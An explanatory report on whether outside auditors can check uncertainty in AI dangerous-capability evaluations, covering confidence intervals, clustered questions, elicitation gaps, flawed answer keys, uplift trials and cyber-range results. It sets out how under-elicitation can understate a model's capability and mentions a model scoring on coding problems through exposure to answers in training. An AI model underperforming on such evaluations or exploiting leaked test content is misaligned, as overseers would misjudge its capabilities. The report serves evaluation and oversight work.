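# Can outside auditors check the uncertainty reported in AI dangerous-capability evaluations?

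## Dangerous-capability evaluations and what an outside check involves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer system. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too. Developers publish the results in a model report, which many call a system card. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing that leads up to the release decision. If a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, for example, its developer may make it decline certain requests from the public.

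Scores from these tests are uncertain. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might answer 78 of another 100 similar questions, and it might score higher if testers reworded the questions or gave it better software to work with. Developers often report a range around a score to express part of this uncertainty. It is a separate question whether people outside the testing team can check that range and find out what it leaves out. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for the validity, transparency and reproducibility of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

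Here, an outside auditor is anyone who checks a result they did not produce, whether a public reader, a contracted evaluator or a government institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditor" more narrowly, for third parties who examine a developer's claims and practices with deep access to non-public information. The wider sense is useful because a reader with only a published model report can perform some checks.

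### Forms of evaluation

The simplest form is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions usually scored by the percentage the model gets right. Questions may be multiple-choice or open-ended, and open-ended answers are graded by an expert, a program or a second language model. In the Virology Capabilities Test, each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores on the test, the questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and that web searches rarely turn up.

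In an agent task, the model receives a goal and works toward it in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget. The software that manages the loop is called the scaffold. Evaluators run the model and scaffold inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems, and typically report the share of tasks the model completed. Tests of hacking ability often take this form.

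In a human uplift trial, researchers give some participants, often chosen at random, access to the model and give others only the tools that people already have, such as internet search. They then compare how well the two groups perform a task. Researchers can also compare one model with another. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the developer Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, a virology trial recorded an average of 4.3 critical failures with that model, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Readers can't tell from the averages alone whether the gap between the two Opus models is meaningful, because that depends on how many people took part and how much their results varied.

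Developers combine these forms and add expert red teaming, in which specialists test the model and give their judgement. The biology chapter of one Anthropic model report lists ten sets of results, including virology tasks, an uplift trial and two red-teaming exercises.

### From a score to a decision

A threshold is the level of capability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a different release decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, gives a hypothetical example of how a score can bear on a threshold. An evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting will count as strong evidence against expert-level ability, 60% being the score of human novices with an undergraduate science background. Answering the questions is probably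 much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that cannot match the novices very likely lacks the capability of concern. A score of 60% or more counts only as minor evidence that the model has the capability, and the evaluator must then test further. Evaluators describe results as "ruling out" or "ruling in" a capability, and a single test may be able to do only one of the two.

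Other thresholds are defined in words. Under OpenAI's framework in *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. No benchmark percentage translates directly into "many" or "hardened". People at the company have to judge whether the scores meet the threshold, and an auditor can check every score without checking that judgment.

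The judgement can also rest on a comparison between models. In June 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. Its reason was that the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. To check that claim, an auditor needs both models' scores and needs to know whether the testers put the same effort into testing each model.

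Some models come close to a capability threshold. In its report on *Claude Fable 5* and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4 (CBRN evaluations)* records that a year earlier the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a lower threshold, and released the model with stronger safeguards. Under such a policy, the upper end of the uncertainty matters more than the score itself, because the developer has to decide how capable the model might be.

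### Recompute, rerun, re-estimate

Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can check a result. From the shallowest check to the deepest, an auditor can recompute a result by repeating the arithmetic on the same data, rerun it by repeating the test with the same protocol, or re-estimate it by measuring the same capability with their own protocol. The National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives the standard scientific vocabulary. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results from studies that address the same question and each collect their own data. Recomputing tests reproducibility, while rerunning and re-estimating both fall under replicability. AI testing needs to distinguish between those two because a rerun uses the original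 prompts and software, including any weaknesses in them.

To recompute a score and its range, an auditor needs the results and the formula. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, gives an example in which a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The department does not name its formula. The Wilson formula, a common choice for percentages, gives 74% to 89%. The textbook shortcut adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors (estimates of the score's standard deviation over repeated sampling) and gives 76% to 90%. A reader can therefore work out which formula was used from the published figures.

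That works only because a single count holds all the relevant information. If the model attempts each question ten times, or if the questions come in batches about the same experiment, two sets of results with the same average can require quite different intervals. The auditor then needs item-level results, meaning the score on each question or task in each run. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) also calls for releasing the content of each item, the test conditions and the model's responses. The paper argues that every benchmark run generates this material and that evaluators routinely discard it once they have the average. Without the responses, an auditor can't regrade the answers and has to trust the original grading. Even a full set of responses wouldn't reveal runs that the tester left out.

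Rerunning an evaluation requires the questions, the prompts, the software and the exact model version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to record full logs of inputs and outputs, the model version, the company that serves the model, the identifier of the code version, and the settings for prompts, text generation and scoring. The benchmark's name is not enough, because the test may have been modified. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of ProtocolQA that it had changed from multiple choice to open answers.

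A rerun will seldom return exactly the same score. The Network notes that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, because of how providers process requests in batches. The auditor must therefore judge whether two scores differ by more than chance allows. The original tester's reported uncertainty can be used for this if it describes the kind of chance variation that affects a rerun. In the Canadian example, the interval accounts for the variation from drawing a new set of similar questions, so a rerun on the same hundred questions should usually land closer to 83 than the interval suggests.

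Few published results include enough information for someone else to rerun the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 public results and found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one of its minimum details for reproduction, such as the temperature or prompt template. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These figures cover public benchmarks of all kinds. Dangerous-capability tests present a further obstacle because they often use unreleased model versions and questions too hazardous to publish.

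To re-estimate a capability, an auditor supplies the questions and methods but needs access to the model and must know which safeguards are active, because a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that does not know. In Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tests because its classifiers detect such work and pass it to Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested Fable 5 with its safeguards on would therefore largely be measuring Opus 4.8.

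Agreement between separate measurements is stronger evidence than agreement on a rerun, because separate measurements share fewer assumptions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that findings from testing by METR, a non-profit evaluator, were consistent with one of Anthropic's own assessments of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the second team may have found a better way to use the model or measured something slightly different.

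### Auditability, accuracy, transparency and validity

A result can be easy to check and still imprecise. Suppose a developer tests a model on 48 questions, obtains a score of 50% with a 95% interval of 36% to 64%, and gives an auditor every response and the formula for the interval. The auditor can confirm the score and the interval, and can also confirm that the test doesn't establish whether the model is above or below a 60% threshold, because the interval includes values on both sides of it.

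Suppose another developer reports 55%, with an interval of 54% to 56%, but discloses neither the number of questions nor the method. Under the usual formula, an interval that narrow requires about 9,500 answers. Those could be answers to 9,500 different questions, or 190 answers to each of 50 questions, in which case the interval doesn't account for the luck of choosing those 50. The reported figure may be accurate, but nobody outside the company can verify it without knowing how it was produced.

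Transparency, the amount a developer makes public, is a separate matter. A model report can run to hundreds of pages and still omit a file that an auditor needs. An institute bound by a confidentiality agreement can check unpublished results and then publish an attestation, a statement confirming that it has seen the withheld details and giving its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

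A test is valid if it measures what the conclusion is about. A developer might publish every question, prompt and response from a quiz on textbook virology, and cite a low score as evidence that its model cannot guide laboratory work. Auditors could recompute the score and rerun the quiz without finding a discrepancy, and the conclusion would still not follow. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a model report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws. The evaluator in their worked example concedes that about 30% of the questions deal with a narrow set of techniques that most misuse would not involve. This limitation would not widen a confidence interval computed from the answers.

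Even a valid result may not hold beyond the conditions of the test. The Computing Community Consortium (2019), summarising the National Academies' definitions, defines generalizability as the extent to which results hold in other contexts or populations. For a dangerous-capability test, the context that matters is the world outside the laboratory, where users may be more patient or better equipped than the testers.

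### Inputs that may have no measurable error

Testers can quantify some sources of uncertainty. They can run a model ten times and measure the spread of its scores, or estimate how much a score would vary across new samples of questions. The effect of prompt wording is harder to quantify. The Canadian department warns that choices of language and writing style can determine the result of an evaluation, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists prompting, context and connected tools among the things that a frontier system's capabilities depend on. A team can try twenty prompts and report the spread of scores, but there is no agreed list of reasonable prompts to sample from, and another team's twenty prompts might produce a different spread.

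Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, through prompting, tools, software, computing budget and further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers obtained and the score better elicitation would have obtained, which is unknown until someone obtains it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. They give the example of a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old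 model, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later systems trained for agent work might depend less on scaffolds, though they called this prediction very uncertain.

Elicitation can also make a score too high, for instance when testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result. But when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the main concern is a score that is too low.

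Suppose a model answers 56% of 1,000 questions correctly. The 95% interval is about 53% to 59%, which is wholly below the 60% threshold. An auditor can confirm the calculation and get close to 56% again by rerunning the test, but both checks use the same prompt and scaffold. If a better prompt would raise the score by five points, to 61%, the model needs further testing. A re-estimate might uncover those five points. If it also returns 56%, a second team has found no better way to use the model. That is some evidence that no better way exists, but it doesn't measure how much higher the model could score if one does. A model that scored 20% would still be below the threshold after a five-point gain, but not after a gain as large as the one Naptime exposed.

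## Confidence intervals and the errors they cover

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in a score. Testers ask only some of the questions they could have asked, and a language model's answers are partly random, so repeating the whole procedure would give a somewhat different score. An interval can cover the variation from the choice of questions, from the randomness in the answers, or both. Errors that shift the score in the same direction every time, such as a wrong answer key or a lenient grader, don't widen the interval.

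### The standard error of a percentage

Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model has probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly. The variance of a single score is its average squared distance from p. That distance is 1 − p when the answer is right and p when it is wrong, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). If testers draw n questions independently, the total score has variance np(1 − p). The average score is the total divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this, √(p(1 − p)/n). Analysts don't know p, so they use the observed average score in its place.

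For the Canadian example of 83 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or about 3.8 percentage points, and the textbook interval runs from 75.6% to 90.4%. The textbook interval is always symmetric around the score, but Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published an interval of 74% to 89%, which extends nine points below the score and six above it. A different formula must have produced the published interval.

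The Wilson formula gives the reported interval of 74% to 89%. It includes every value of p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the score. The similar Agresti–Coull formula gives the same rounded interval, so a reader can rule out the textbook method but can't be certain which of these two the department used. The choice of formula hardly matters with 100 questions but matters a great deal with ten.

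### Questions, runs or both

An interval computed from one run of a test combines two sources of random variation. Miller (2024) separated them in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, when few question benchmarks reported error bars. Some questions are harder than others, so the average score a model would get over endless repeats of a question differs between questions. Q is the variance of those averages. The model's scores also vary between repeats of the same question, and R is the average of that variance across questions. If testers ask n questions and run the whole test K times, the variance of the overall score is Q/n + R/(nK).

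More runs shrink only the R part. Miller illustrates this with a test whose questions have chances of a correct answer spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes Q equal to 1/12 and R 1/6. With 100 such questions, the standard errors are as follows.

| What the interval describes | Variance of the score | Standard error, one run | Standard error, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns of the same questions | R/(nK) | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
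| New questions, with chance in the answers averaged away | Q/n | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| New questions and new runs | Q/n + R/(nK) | 5.0 points | 3.2 points |

Treating the ten runs as 1,000 separate answers gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is half the correct figure for new questions and somewhat too large for reruns. Miller warns against this pooling because several answers to one question are not independent. The correct method is to average each question's scores across runs, then compute the standard error from the 100 averages.

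An auditor who reruns a test needs to know how much its score varies between runs. In Miller's illustration, two ten-run averages on the same questions should differ by less than about 3.6 points in 95% of cases. A five-point discrepancy would therefore suggest that something in the model, software or grading had changed. If the original report gave only the interval for new questions and new runs, about ±6.2 points, the auditor might wrongly attribute the discrepancy to chance.

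Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, makes reruns agree almost perfectly, but Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce variance. In one of his examples, a true/false test, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero each of those chances becomes 0 or 1, and Q triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for new questions then stays at 5.0 points however many times testers repeat the test. The expected score can also shift, rising from 67% to 75% in another of his examples.

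An auditor can also learn about the model from the split between Q and R. Princeton CITP's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 models with five runs per task, notes that two agents can have the same accuracy while one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. This difference matters for dangerous capabilities because an attacker who can retry will eventually succeed at tasks the agent fails only some of the time. An auditor could tell the two agents apart from the result of every task in every run, but not from an average and its interval.

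### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) defines two of the quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from random variation in the model's answers, while uncertainty about generalized accuracy also comes from the choice of questions.

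Claims about dangerous capabilities usually concern generalized accuracy. A developer who reports a low score on 48 virology questions wants to draw a conclusion about virology in general. The interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the questions are like a random draw from a larger population, which Miller calls hypothetical and unseen. In practice, experts write the questions they can think of and discard the ones that don't work, so an auditor can check the interval's arithmetic but cannot list the population it refers to.

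Keller and colleagues compared three methods by testing 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (a set of hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The simple-average method calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy (accuracy on fresh questions) but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). An alternative that uses several trials per question gives narrower intervals for both. Some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An auditor could then confirm that one model beats the other on those questions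 without having good evidence that it would do so on a fresh set.

The third method, the generalized linear mixed model, gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. Its simplest form assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) equal the AI model's capability minus the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. The method is old, but few AI evaluators use it. The safety paper *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses it with a separate term for each prompt, because the same prompts recur under several test conditions.

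Mixed models also estimate how much results vary between questions and within them. A set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to a given table question were more consistent from run to run than their answers to a given fallacy question, but their results varied more between table questions. Mixed models' estimates of question difficulty can also help identify faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models.

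The extra precision of a mixed model depends on extra assumptions, and NIST reports good results for mixed models that are "well specified". A reader can often recompute the interval for a simple average from the score and the number of questions, but checking a mixed model's interval requires the item-level results and the exact specification. If the evaluators fitted many AI models together, the reader needs the results for all of them, because each AI model's answers help estimate how hard the questions are.

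### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above assume that questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, one experiment or one computer network. A model that misunderstands an experiment tends to get all the questions about it wrong, so another question on the same experiment adds less information than a question on a new one.

Miller adapted a remedy from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each group to the ordinary variance. He applied it to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

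An auditor who knows the group sizes can estimate the correction with a formula from survey sampling. Grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring language models' cultural values, credits this multiplier, called the "design effect", to the statistician Kish. For MGSM, Miller's figures imply a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. The 2,500 questions therefore provide as much information as about 700 independent ones.

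Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups, and they tend to be too small. *GYROval* gives a customary minimum of about 50 groups. A hacking test with 200 subtasks spread over eight simulated networks has only eight groups, so its published interval will probably be too narrow even if the evaluators used the clustered formula. Model reports usually make the number of questions easy to find, but an auditor of such a test should look for the number of networks.

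### Comparing two models

The Canadian department also compares its model that scored 83% with one that scored 87%, and notes that because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to call either model better. Checking for overlap is more cautious than testing the difference directly. When two independent scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but in a direct test the difference is significant at 2.8.

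The direct test calculates the standard error of the difference as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For scores of 83% and 87%, the difference is 4 points, ±9.9. If both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each question, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the interval shrinks to ±7.0 points. It still includes zero, but this paired method would detect some differences that the unpaired one would miss.

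Readers can run the crude test on any two published scores with standard errors, but the paired test requires item-level results or the correlation. The choice of test affects claims such as Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 5 was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research. Small gaps are common in ordinary benchmarks as well. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

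### Working backwards from a published interval

The STREAM standard includes a fictional model report, in which McCaslin and colleagues give a mean score of 47.3%, a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, and a standard deviation of 8.2 points, all based on ten runs of a 48-question test. They don't state which source of random variation the interval covers. Under the standard, evaluators should report a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, but they can choose the measure.

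If the interval describes variation between reruns, the standard error is 8.2/√10, or 2.6 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives ±5.1, and multiplying by 2, a common rounding of 1.96, gives exactly the published limits. So the interval almost certainly describes how the average would vary if the testers ran the same 48 questions again. It is slightly too narrow even for that, because the standard correction for having only ten runs would give 41.4% to 53.2%.

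The choice of questions could add much more uncertainty. If graders had marked each of the 48 questions right or wrong, and the model had answered each one the same way in every run, the standard error would be √(0.473 × 0.527/48), or 7.2 points. The interval for new questions would then be about ±14 points, from 33% to 61%. An upper limit of 52.5% is enough to conclude that the model is below the 60% threshold in the standard's troubleshooting example, but an upper limit of 61% leaves open whether the model reaches it.

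However, the fictional test awards partial credit. Each question has about six laboratory steps, and each correct step earns a point. If the model's results on each step were independent, the test would behave like 288 small questions, and the interval for new questions would be about ±5.8 points. A correlation of 0.3 between steps in the same question would multiply the variance by 2.5 (the design effect) and widen the interval to about ±9. Averaging over ten runs would narrow both intervals if the model's answers varied from run to run. The true interval is narrower than ±14, but an auditor would need the scores on individual questions to calculate it.

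The best of the ten runs scored 68.8%, but McCaslin and colleagues mention that its prompt used a slightly different, more academic framing. An auditor can calculate, using only the published mean, standard deviation and maximum, that the other nine runs averaged about 44.9%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Most of the reported spread therefore came from the one run with a different prompt, so the interval mixes chance with a deliberate change to the test.

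Elsewhere, the fictional report labels the same score and interval "Mean of 5 runs". Five runs with a standard deviation of 8.2 points would give an interval of about ±7.2 points. In a real report, an auditor would have to ask which number of runs was correct. A reader can find such discrepancies with a calculator, but only if the report gives the standard deviation and the number of runs along with the interval.

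### Ten attempts at one cyber range

Tests of long tasks often include very few attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to attack, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on such multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* quotes AISI's result that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the same model had completed them in 6 of 10.

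The Wilson intervals overlap heavily, at about 11% to 60% for the April version and 31% to 83% for the May version. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, a gap of at least three successes in either direction would still occur about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version. Attempts are expensive because AISI's tests let models use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

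AISI concluded that later versions of a model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates of what frontier systems can do. The counts on "The Last Ones" only weakly support this, but the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

These intervals cover only the variation between reruns. All ten attempts used the same network, so the number of questions in Miller's formula is one, and the results don't show how success would vary across other networks. AISI built the range to represent small undefended company networks. An interval for such networks in general would require results from many ranges rather than more attempts at this one.

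Counting only finished runs also discards how far the unfinished ones got. A chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* shows OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each completing about 22 of the 32 steps on average at the largest budget. An auditor could compare the models more precisely with the number of steps completed in each attempt than with the counts of finished runs. For GPT-5.5, those counts differ between sources. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, a news article on the first results, gives 2 successes in 10 attempts, and AISI's May post gives 3 in 10. A difference of one success could easily be due to chance. But if AISI made ten new attempts, a reader should combine the two sets into 5 of 20, and if it rescored the old ones, the reader should use only the later figure.

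Small samples cause the most trouble when a model never succeeds. For 0 successes in 10 attempts, the textbook formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, as if failure were certain. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 28%. Bringing its upper limit below 5% would take 73 consecutive failures, and that limit would apply only to the task, prompt and software tested.

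### A trial that counted people

The sample in a human uplift trial consists of participants instead of benchmark questions. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a non-pathogenic virus.

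Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant benefit, but it does not rule out uplift, because the interval includes effects ranging from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to raising it to about 2.6 times the rate without language models.

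The trial was large for its kind, with 153 participants, but only nine succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The precision of a trial like this depends much more on the number of successes than on the number of participants.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combined all five laboratory tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models multiplied success on the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.) For a similar but untested task, the estimate was 1.42, with a wider interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The first estimate parallels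 benchmark accuracy and the second parallels generalized accuracy, with laboratory tasks in place of questions. Five tasks provide little information about how much such tasks differ, so the interval for an untested task must depend partly on the model's assumptions.

An outsider can recompute the success rates and the interval around their ratio from the counts alone. Hong and colleagues also published their analysis code and registered their plans in advance. Their first choice for the main statistical test relies on large numbers of successes, so they switched to Fisher's exact test when successes turned out to be rare. The registered plan shows that they made this change before they knew which participants had used language models. All of the trial's intervals apply to the models of mid-2025 and don't account for improvements since then.

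## Errors in test questions, grading and human baselines

A sampling interval leaves out any error that recurs each time testers repeat the procedure. If a grader is always too lenient, for example, every score is raised, and testing more questions gives a narrower interval around the wrong value. Grading that is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient only adds noise, which widens the interval.

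### Wrong answer keys

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions on a four-option test. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly will score about 81%, because it will be marked wrong on almost every question with a wrong key. A model that guesses at random will still score 25%, because a guess is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. Wrong keys therefore lower the scores of capable models most, and those models are the ones likely to be near a threshold.

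Evaluators can estimate the error rate by asking experts who didn't write the questions to answer a random sample without seeing the answer key. Under the STREAM standard, a model report should state who wrote the key or grading rubric and whether anyone checked it independently. In McCaslin and colleagues' fictional report for the standard, two further experts check the material, and the evaluators drop five questions on which these experts disagreed. Dropping disputed questions removes some questions with wrong keys, but it may also remove the hardest questions and make the test easier. When the questions are too hazardous to publish, an outsider needs to know how many questions the experts checked, how the evaluators chose them, and how many errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong or wrong answers to be marked correct.

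The best-documented errors are in SWE-bench Verified, a general coding benchmark rather than a test of dangerous capabilities. It has 500 problems from real open-source projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests that the model never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The tests for 35.5% of the 138 required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name missing from the problem description. The tests for 18.8% checked for features missing from the description.

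OpenAI selected these problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362. An audit of failures is also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models pass those.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed the tests. The automated pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers also judged code quality, so part of the gap reflects a higher standard rather than faulty tests. Among 27 problems with changes that had failed the tests, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid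 change. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's much higher figure, because OpenAI looked for flaws in problems that a strong model kept failing.

Exposure to the answers during training raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points of its benchmark score. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to release notes containing a parameter name that the hidden tests required. A single score combines the points lost to strict tests with the points gained from exposure, and an interval around that score does not show either effect.

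OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation when its own review found flaws in about 30% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had already reached 80.3%. If both percentages refer to the same tasks, the best-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the flawed ones. An auditor therefore can't correct a score by subtracting the share of flawed tasks.

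### Answer format and the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test shows how the answer format can hide a difference between models. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test, supplied 350 virology troubleshooting questions for OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. OpenAI had the models pick one answer from several. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a format in which the model identifies every correct statement. When SecureBio tested the two models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

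If each of the 350 questions counts as one right-or-wrong answer, a score of 59% has a 95% interval of about 54% to 64%, and the difference between the models is zero, give or take 7.3 points. That second interval covers only single-answer accuracy. If the models are equally good at picking one answer, more questions would narrow the interval around zero and make the tie look more certain. The results don't measure how well either model identifies all the correct statements, so no interval computed from them could have revealed the nine-point gap.

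In the harder format, assuming one run on the 322 questions of SecureBio's current test, the gap has an interval of roughly 1.5 to 16.5 points, so it is probably real. The drop from 59% to 44% is not due to format alone. Reed and colleagues mention that OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

They suggest that the easier format may have stopped separating the models. A simplified calculation shows why the harder format might separate them. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly gets all five right 35% of the time, and a model that judges 85% correctly does so 44% of the time. In the single-answer format, a model may need to recognise only one clearly correct statement, and better judgement of the others would not raise its score. Guessing also succeeds less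 often in the harder format, since a random answer is right about 3% of the time with five statements, compared with 20% when choosing one of five options.

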